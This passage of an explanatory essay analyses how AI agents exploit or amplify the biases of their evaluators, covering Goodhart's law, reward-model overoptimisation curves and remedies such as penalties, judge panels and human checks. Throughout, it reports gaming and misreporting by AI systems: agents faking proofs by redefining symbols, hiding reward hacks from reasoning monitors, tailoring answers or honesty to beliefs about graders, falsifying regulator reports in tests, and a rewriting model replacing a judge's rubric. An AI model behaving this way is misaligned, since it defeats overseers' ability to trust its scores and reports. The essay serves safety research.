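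The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar process among research agents at Google DeepMind. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

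Outside controlled experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents learned to cheat from one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents inclined to cheat as well as encouraging cheating. Vaid avoided this problem by planting cheats in files that agents received regardless of that inclination.

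The habit that Vaid's agents picked up lasted mainly within a conversation, because their weights never changed. Given a new problem and an empty file, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a training set, as the goblins did.

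## How this relates to Goodhart's law

In nine of Wang's twelve pairings, the judge at first rejected most of the agent's wrong answers. Late in training, it accepted most of them in all but one pairing. Researchers often call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A later and better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the number people are trying to raise, which in a training loop is the evaluator's score, not the thing the score stands for.

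*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four kinds, only some of which require a biased judge.

| Kind | An example with a judge and an agent | Does it need a biased judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest-scoring of 16 essays is partly the one the judge overrated most | No, noise is enough |
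| Extremal | Longer answers were better in a reward model's training data, so the agent writes answers far longer than any in that data | Yes, but the bias may show only on outputs that the starting agent never produces |
| Causal | Careful writers tend to cite sources, so the agent adds citations without taking more care | Usually, because the judge has to reward the citation itself |
| Adversarial | An agent works out what the judge will check and neglects the rest, or resubmits bad work until it passes | No, an agent can exploit either bias or noise |

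The exception in the causal row is an agent that changes the recorded score directly, as a teacher might alter a grade. This works even if the judge makes no errors.

### What noise can do without bias

Suppose an essay's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 essays then scores about 2.5 above average, with half of that coming from quality and half from error. Choosing from more essays would keep raising the quality of the chosen essay, but only half as fast as its score. In this simple kind of regressional Goodhart, the score overstates the chosen essay's quality, but selecting by score never lowers that quality.

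Other errors can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the score equals the goal plus an error, and finds that the result depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough compared with very good outputs, then among the highest-scoring outputs, the goal's value falls as the score rises.

Two imaginary judges illustrate this. Half of an agent's drafts are right, and each judge picks the draft it scores highest out of N. Judge A gives right drafts 1 and wrong drafts 0, except that it misreads one draft in a hundred and gives it a random score between −100 and 100. Judge B always gives right drafts 1. It gives a wrong draft 5 one time in ten and −0.56 the rest of the time, so its scores for wrong drafts average about zero. Neither judge has a bias, since neither prefers any feature among equally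 good drafts.

| Drafts (N) | Chosen draft is right, judge A | Chosen draft is right, judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 93% | 77% |
| 16 | 96% | 44% |
| 64 | 86% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | under 1% |

With judge A, accuracy rises and then returns to its starting value, but can't fall below it. The same is true whenever errors are equally likely on good and bad answers. Any rule that favours high scores then gives a better answer at least as much weight, on average, as a worse one, so by the covariance theorem the average quality can't fall below its starting value. Judge B's errors are larger on wrong answers, so this guarantee doesn't apply and the agent may end up worse than it started.

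This gives a rough test for real judges. In ten of Wang's twelve pairings, accuracy ended below its starting value. Judging errors unrelated to quality couldn't have caused that decline on their own. The training procedure could have done some damage, but the smaller agent lost only about a point when it trained on the answer key.

Averaging many scores for each draft would repair both judges, though it wouldn't remove a bias.

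### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

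The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting agent, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The starting agent's score counts as zero, and d measures how far optimisation has gone. Both α and β are constants fitted to the data, so this β is not the optimisation strength. A larger β means that the gold score starts to fall sooner.

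The slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of d² = 4. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak corresponds to about 147 drafts.

| Drafts (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
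| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and its predictions held when they checked it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, so it can't be used to predict the effect of the first few training steps.

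The fitted β for best-of-N shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The size of the agent mattered much less. Agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. This is mild evidence against the idea that exploitation depends on how much more capable the agent is than its judge, though it comes from only two agent sizes.

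According to Gao and colleagues, regressional Goodhart makes the gold score climb more slowly than the reward model's own score, which lowers α relative to that score's slope. They attribute most of the later decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, so we can't distinguish the two from the curves.

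The large reward model also can't reveal a bias it shares with the small ones. If it had learned people's preference for agreement, an agent that became more sycophantic would have appeared to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and many evaluator biases come from such a mismatch.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train an agent on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. GPT-4's verdicts were used only to measure the outcome, not to train the agents.

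Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The K part comes from the statistics of picking winners. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, and best-of-N has a KL divergence of about ln N. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In their model, the data carry no information about any other answer, so optimisation can't do better than finding the best of those.

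They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M went from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score that each learned model could reach closely followed √ln M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest model, ln M fitted almost as well. Either way, the best score rises very slowly with more data. Doubling √ln M requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

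Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. A prompted judge has no corresponding amount of data, so the formula gives no budget for training against one. Larger prompted and fine-tuned judges tend to delay the decline, as in the runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues, but this evidence doesn't give developers a curve they could use to decide when to stop training.

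### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

Causal Goodhart can arise when a developer acts on the sign of a problem rather than the problem itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, pressure against reward hacking affected the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

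The 61% drop in vocabulary makes the change in openness look larger than it was. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10% (1.26 × 63.6/88.8 ≈ 0.90), while silent hacks became about four times as common. Most of the drop in vocabulary must therefore have come from the model writing less about the hacks it still mentioned, or using other words for them.

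At the start of the run, a mention of hacking was a good sign that a hack would follow. The penalty weakened this link by discouraging mentions, while hacks increased. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run.

This is also an evaluator bias in the ordinary sense, because two solutions that use the same shortcut are equally bad, but the one whose reasoning mentions the shortcut scores lower. Reasoning that left out the shortcut then became more common. It is impossible to tell whether this omission was amplified in the strict sense without knowing how strongly the penalty favoured it.

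Light pressure of this kind may still be useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was weak. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that training favours breaking a rule whenever that earns more reward on average, after penalties, than keeping it.

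### Agents that act on beliefs about the grader

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form of adversarial Goodhart with the story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The breeders knew about the bounty, but an agent can end up behaving like them without any such knowledge, because training makes whatever behavior scored well more common.

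Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might no longer hold for models capable of them. Some models now reason about their graders. In one test, a version of an OpenAI model from late in training received a prompt that asked for a random odd number but also contained stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

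Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe the test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and call this behaviour reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. It may seek approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may be following a narrow habit without considering the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. The two can be impossible to tell apart while the grader stays the same. If the models' beliefs about the grader change, the reward-seeking model should change its behaviour, but the habit should persist.

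Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs. Simply telling a model what its grader wants is unreliable, because the model may not believe it. They instead trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The grader gap is

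rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the leadership likes them.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A fixed habit gives a gap of zero because it is the same in both copies. A model that sides with the leadership has a negative gap.

Across three features of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow between successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other.

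The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model became more responsive to graders in particular. Later versions might have absorbed the invented documents more thoroughly, which would increase any existing preference for the grader but still produce no gap between two authorities that the model weighed equally.

The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's willingness to keep its promise depended heavily, and much more than the early version's, on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or completion at any cost. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. A model could therefore do well on such tests just because it had guessed what they rewarded.

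To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose dispositions they already knew. The average grader gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack and 33 in the original, which shows that a model can have a sizeable gap without extra training in reward hacking. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up reward hacking less strongly. They also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the measurement correctly identified whom each model had been trained to flatter.

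*why do models task game* gives similar evidence for a different model. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability, and on whether partial success earned points, so its gaming wasn't a crude habit.

One explanation for the growth of reward-seeking is that working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every training environment, while a trick for one coding environment earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if the training environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, the December 2026 framework by van der Weij and colleagues, similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours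 strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This pressure won't be easy to avoid, because narrow training produces narrow skills and developers therefore have good reason to vary it.

Companies form beliefs about evaluators too. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a developer who wants to score well on a benchmark that covers only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the benchmark's tasks are public and fixed, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. Drawing the tasks at random from a private set encourages broader improvement, but every published round reveals more about which tasks the evaluator tends to use. In their model, the ceiling on society's loss grows in proportion to

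m / (m + F),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed each round, the ceiling reaches 17% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 67% after 100. This is a worst case, and the actual loss could be much smaller. But it is a second way for repetition to strengthen an evaluator's influence, and it works through what the developer learns about the evaluator, even if no verdict ever feeds into training.

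### Whether amplification is Goodhart's law renamed

Goodhart's law arguably already covers the amplification of an evaluator's biases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the law a "misspecification-amplifying effect", meaning that optimisation turns a small mistake in the stated goal into a large one in the outcome. A judge's slight preference for bullet points is one such small mistake, and extremal and causal Goodhart already describe how such mistakes grow.

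The trouble is that the preference can grow while the target improves. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right and half use bullet points, with no connection between the two. A right answer scores 1 more than a wrong one, and bullet points add 0.5. KL-penalised training then gives these results:

| β (optimisation strength) | Right answers | Answers with bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
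| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |

The judge prefers bullet points 62% of the time when the answers are equally good, while an agent trained on the answer key would use them half the time. At β = 5, the agent has therefore amplified the bias in the strict sense, although its accuracy has never fallen. Stronger training would further increase both its bias and its accuracy.

The habit also begins to grow at once. Under weak optimisation, the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to β, so even slight pressure lets a bias have an effect. In the sample best-of-N curve, the gold score keeps rising until about 147 drafts, but a feature that breaks ties between equally scored drafts can go from 10% to 81% with only 16. If a developer stopped exactly at the gold score's peak, the agent would already have the habit.

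A defender of the renaming view could answer that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition concerns the relationship between the score and the goal, not the target's level. In the bullet-point example, that relationship weakens, with the correlation between score and correctness across the agent's answers falling from 0.89 before training to 0.52 at β = 5. By the definition, this is a Goodhart effect even though accuracy rises sharply.

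But a weaker correlation doesn't show that the agent has taken on the judge's preferences, because the correlation would also fall if the judge had no bias. If the judge made random errors of the same size instead of preferring bullet points, with a new error on each reading, training would average the errors out. At β = 5 the agent would reach the same 99% accuracy and still use bullet points half the time. The correlation would still fall from 0.89 to 0.31, because nearly every answer would be right and the scores would have little difference in quality to reflect.

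The two ideas are still different if we accept the defender's better reply, that the target was too narrow. The reply is fair: if it matters that 92% of answers look alike, the target should include variety, and the agent got worse by that measure. But if nobody minds the bullet points, the agent has amplified the judge's preference without doing worse on any reasonable target. And if we count any unwelcome change as a fall in the target, we can no longer use Goodhart's law to predict which changes to expect.

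Goodhart's law can also do serious damage when the evaluator has no bias to amplify. Judge B had no preference among equally good drafts, but with 64 drafts it lowered accuracy from 50% to 4%.

Bias amplification and Goodhart's law overlap when the favoured feature tends to come with worse answers, as agreement does when a user is mistaken. Amplifying the feature then makes the answers worse, and it is fair to call this Goodhart's law. But a developer needs to know which behaviour has changed in order to fix it. A falling gold score looks the same whether the agent has become more flattering, more verbose or better at hiding its mistakes, so someone has to measure how often each occurs.

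## What weakens the effect, and what fails to

A developer who knows which of the agent's habits has grown, and how much it inflates the score, can correct the score directly. Other remedies limit how strongly training optimises for the score, change the evaluator, or bring in evidence from outside the feedback loop.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. Training raises a behaviour's share when m₁, the average exponential weight of answers with the behaviour, exceeds m₀, the average for answers without it. Subtracting λ from the score of every answer with the behaviour multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ). The share then stays where it started if

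exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀.

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. The general solution is therefore

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)).

If an answer's score depends only on agreement, which adds 0.5, then m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5β), so λ is 0.5 at every β and the penalty equals the reward gap. An agent that agrees 10% of the time at the start still agrees 10% of the time after ten rounds.

Among policies that don't increase agreement, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favours the higher-scoring answers within the agreeing and non-agreeing groups.

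When scores vary within the groups, the penalty no longer equals the average gap. In the earlier flattery example, flattering answers score 0.95 less than plain ones on average, but one flattering answer in a hundred scores 5. The formula gives a penalty of 0 at β = 1, 1.70 at β = 2 and 2.46 at β = 3. At β = 2 the penalty holds flattery at 10% of answers, but it doesn't control which kind of flattery the agent uses, and more than 99% of the flattering answers now score 5.

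To apply the penalty, a developer has to know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would also discourage the agent from agreeing with users who are right. The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, which could be a language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the agent's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, for example in a selective choice of facts, and that an agent trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

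Penalising detected agreement can fail badly even when the detector is fairly good. Suppose it recognises four in five of the starting agent's agreeing answers and never flags a correction. With a penalty of 0.5 and β = 10, agreement still rises from 10% to 77%, compared with 94% without a penalty. The detector misses almost all of this agreement, so the share of answers it flags falls from 8% to 2%, and agreement appears to have declined.

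Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, which found that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. That supports the general approach, but best-of-N only selects among the agent's existing drafts, so the agent can't learn what the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This holds average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. A penalty can also push an agent towards a different exploit, as the formatting penalty did when it increased copying.

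### Limiting the optimiser

A KL penalty limits good and bad changes alike. In the earlier example where a right answer adds 1 to the score and bullet points add 0.5, training raises the log-odds of a right answer by β and the log-odds of bullet points by β/2. A heavier KL penalty lowers β, which shrinks both increases but leaves their ratio at two to one.

A hard cap on the divergence limits a habit only if the cap is tight. Raising a habit from 10% of answers to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.51, and raising it to 100% requires at least ln 10, or 2.30. In the sample best-of-N curve given earlier, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4, so a cap set at that peak would still allow the agent to adopt the habit in every answer.

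Liu and colleagues (March 2026) trained a Llama agent against their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, with no KL penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The agent exploited the judge in every case. Liu and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues had also found no measurable gain in the gold score from a KL penalty. The test covered only one agent and one judge, and a heavier penalty might still work, though it would also slow useful learning.

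The training method may have worked against the penalty, because when answers are otherwise equal, it gives a tiny preference as much weight as a large one. It scores eight answers to the same prompt, then divides each score's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If four plain answers score 7.00 and four with bullet points score 7.01, the plain answers end up with −1 and the others with +1, the same as if the scores had been 3 and 9.

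Early stopping can prevent a loss of quality if the developer can tell when the gold score peaks. The judge's own score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs access during training to a gold standard that the agent can't exploit. Even then, the agent may have adapted to the judge's biases by the time the gold score peaks.

Developers can also discount scores that look uncertain. One method has several judges score each answer and subtracts more when they disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this misses the most dangerous errors. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u of its own. With J judges,

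variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement between judges doesn't measure the error they share. If five judges have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.2, and their disagreement (the variance among their scores) is 0.8. If they instead share an error with a variance of 1, and their independent errors each have a variance of 0.1, the error variance is 1.02 and the disagreement is only 0.08. The second panel looks ten times as certain, but its error variance is about five times as large. Lowering an answer's score when judges disagree would therefore steer an agent from answers that fool one judge towards answers that fool all five.

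Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all five judges add 0.5 for flattery, their scores are identical to those unbiased judges would give if flattery really made answers 0.5 better. Liu weighted verdicts by a single judge's stated confidence for agents that choose among strategies, but this has not been shown to help more than taking smaller steps.

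### Adding judges

Averaging several judges cancels biases that point in different directions. In Soumik's test, three judges favoured padded answers and two did not, so their average verbosity score was only 0.18. But all five judges favoured markdown to some degree, and their average style score was still 0.53.

One way to express how much a panel helps is to count the independent judges it is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

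n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, however many judges it has. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, which made nine judges worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The shared errors also favored one label, a bias that an agent could exploit. Wrongly choosing "contradiction" accounted for 51% of them, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions.

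Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to label e-commerce data, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. With errors this correlated, the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed every individual judge.

Afrin and Shihab work out what this means for best-of-N. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the panel overrates the chosen answer, on average, by at most

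√(2v ln N),

apart from any constant error on the prompt. Here v is the variance of the panel's average error. If errors in scores were as correlated as those of the nine judges, v would be 2.18 times smaller than for one judge, and the bound would fall by about a third. The panel could choose among roughly 420 drafts before reaching the bound that applies to a single judge with 16. So a panel allows more search but doesn't make it safe. The bound extends to agents that adapt only if the judges' errors stay as small and as balanced on the new answers as on the old ones. An agent that has learned a blind spot violates that condition.

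Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both for reinforcement learning and for choosing among drafts. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and they generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when only their fine-tuning differed. Some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the corresponding theory, in which training against an ensemble whose members share a bias converges to the policy that their biased average favours.

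Averaging the rewards from several judges weakens a bias that only one of them has, but doesn't remove it. If one judge in five has a reward gap of 0.5 and the others have none, the average gap is 0.1. Ten rounds at β = 1 with a moving reference then raise the behaviour's frequency from 10% to 23%, compared with 94% under the biased judge alone. With the averaged reward, the behaviour reaches 94% after fifty rounds.

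### Retraining the judge

The agent's new outputs are useful for retraining a judge because the agent has learned to produce answers the judge gets wrong. In the earlier example of a judge with a blind spot for one confident style, wrong answers in that style rise from 5% of the agent's output to about 42% after training at β = 20, so a small batch of new labels would include many of them.

Those labels have to come from a source the agent hasn't fooled. In the runs where agents also deceived the gold standard, its labels would have taught the judge to keep accepting the deception. Retraining also corrects only the errors the agent has found so far. Liu and colleagues recommend developing judges against adversarial outputs, but leave this to future work.

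Rewriting the judge's instructions takes less work, but it has a poor record. Wahi tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 code repositories closer to reference scores. The judge matched 25 scores exactly at first, and between 23 and 25 through four rounds of clearer definitions, rules and reasoning steps. It matched 28 when it had to give its reasons before its score. Wahi takes this as evidence that constraining the form of a judgement works better than giving advice about its content, but three extra matches are weak support. Also, engineers set only 15 of the reference scores, and a model calibrated to those set the rest.

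### Bias-bounded evaluation

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a formal guarantee for judges, partly with autonomous feedback loops in mind. A developer picks a kind of change that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measures how far it moves the judge's scores. The method then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. This guarantees that the scores before and after such a change differ by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. In a test of four judges on a 500-question benchmark, the method met this standard at τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The adjusted scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99.

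The guarantee covers one fixed set of answers, so it doesn't extend to the new answers an agent produces after each update. Within that set, it covers the kinds of change the developer measured and any unknown biases whose effect is no larger. It also assumes that only one answer in the set changes, but an agent in training may reformat all of them. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the scores are correct.

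Feuer and colleagues didn't test the method in a training loop, and there is reason to doubt that it would prevent amplification there. Their theorem allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, including almost none, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the noise. A sensitive judge can meet the standard only because the method shrinks its scores. But halving every score has the same effect on KL-penalised training as halving β, which slows learning of both quality and bias equally. Shrinking the scores doesn't change which of N drafts ranks highest, and the training method used by Liu and colleagues would undo the shrinking by dividing scores by the group's standard deviation. The noise has no preferred direction, so it would tend to average out over thousands of scores.

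### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Wahi ran commercial loops in which one language model rewrote another's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error happened to fall from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the placeholder. In another case, new instructions made an agent fill its explanations with terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

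Wahi's remedy is to screen edits with fixed rules whose rejections an LLM reviewer can't reverse. Before the reviewer sees an edit, a program limits its size, searches it for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format still works. A frozen holdout, a set of test cases that the rewriting model never sees, provides a second check. Some test sets also include a case that no honest analysis could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

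Over about fifty rounds on ten sets of tasks, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the LLM reviewer had approved but that lowered the pass rate when the agent ran, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total somewhat overstates what the rules achieved. It includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says the automatic gate promoted and a person caught, and two rejections that enforced a stricter limit on examples than the rewriting model's instructions did.

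The holdout evidence is limited. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases. Most other holdouts had between four and eight cases. A holdout mainly detects memorised cases, and it can't reveal a judge's bias if the same judge scores it, because wording that the judge favours raises the score on both sets.

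Wahi admits several further weaknesses. The reviewer is itself a language model, and the edits it reads are written to win its approval. The rewriting model gets up to three attempts and retains earlier objections, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the edit. The fixed rules catch only wording that someone anticipated, and an agent could avoid the cheating alarm by failing the impossible case on purpose. Wahi's account also comes from systems in use, without a controlled comparison of loops with and without these safeguards.

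### Repeated human validation

Judges can lose their value even when no training algorithm optimises against them, because developers adapt too. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how this happens with systems that search documents and answer questions. Researchers confirm that a judge's ratings of existing systems match human ratings. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, to rank documents or filter training data. The new systems often improve by human assessment, but the judge is now grading systems built to favour the same things it rewards. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a keyword-ranking method, and then finding that BM25 scores perfectly.

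Developers can also copy most safeguards, including ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts, into their own systems. Model families share pretraining data, according to the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, so a judge from another family isn't fully independent either. Dietz concludes that people must judge fresh outputs from current systems in every evaluation cycle. The LLM judge's scores are then valid only for systems like those people have just checked.

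Dietz argues, without a new experiment, that developers can't embed human judgement in a system the way they can embed a judge. That claim needs a qualification, because developers train reward models on human choices, and OpenAI used thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update that became sycophantic. Human judgements provide an independent check only if developers keep them out of training and the raters don't share the bias in question.

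Such a check can use a small sample when a judge has failed badly. A sample of 100 wrong answers, with a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, would have revealed the rise in false acceptances even for the most resistant judge in Wang's runs. Choosing when to check is harder, because the fooled fraction reached 0.3 within 49 training steps in all twelve of Wang's pairings. A check made only before release would find the damage after it had happened.

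### Conditions that strengthen or weaken amplification

The ratings below are for each method's effect on an agent in a closed loop. They can differ from the evidence that the method works on a fixed set of answers.

| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger optimisation, or more rounds with a moving reference | Strengthens | Strong in theory; best-of-N tests by Shapira and colleagues support the direction |
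| Answers that are otherwise nearly equal | Strengthens under best-of-N or normalised scores | Follows from the formulas; little direct testing |
| A judge that separates right from wrong well | Weakens | Moderate: Wang's 12 pairings |
| A separate context for the judge | Weakens | Weak: one essay experiment with older models |
| A penalty matched to the reward gap | Cancels, if the detector is reliable | Proved in theory; untested in training |
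| A KL penalty | Slows the habit and useful learning alike | Moderate: theory, and no benefit in tests by Liu and colleagues |
| Early stopping | Limits lost quality more than the habit | Moderate; requires a sound gold standard |
| Discounts for disagreement | Weaken only errors that judges don't share | Proved in theory under simple assumptions |
| A panel of judges | Weakens biases that members don't share | Strong: training by Eisenstein and colleagues, and measured error correlations |
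| Retraining the judge on new outputs | Should weaken exploits already found | Weak: plausible, with little direct testing |
| Bias-bounded evaluation | Unknown, probably small | Guarantee proved for fixed answers; untested in a loop |
| Fixed rules and holdouts | Block anticipated exploits and expose memorised cases | Weak: Wahi's field report, without a controlled comparison |
| Fresh human judgements | Reveal the effect, so that developers can act | Weak to moderate: Dietz's argument, and human checks in several experiments |
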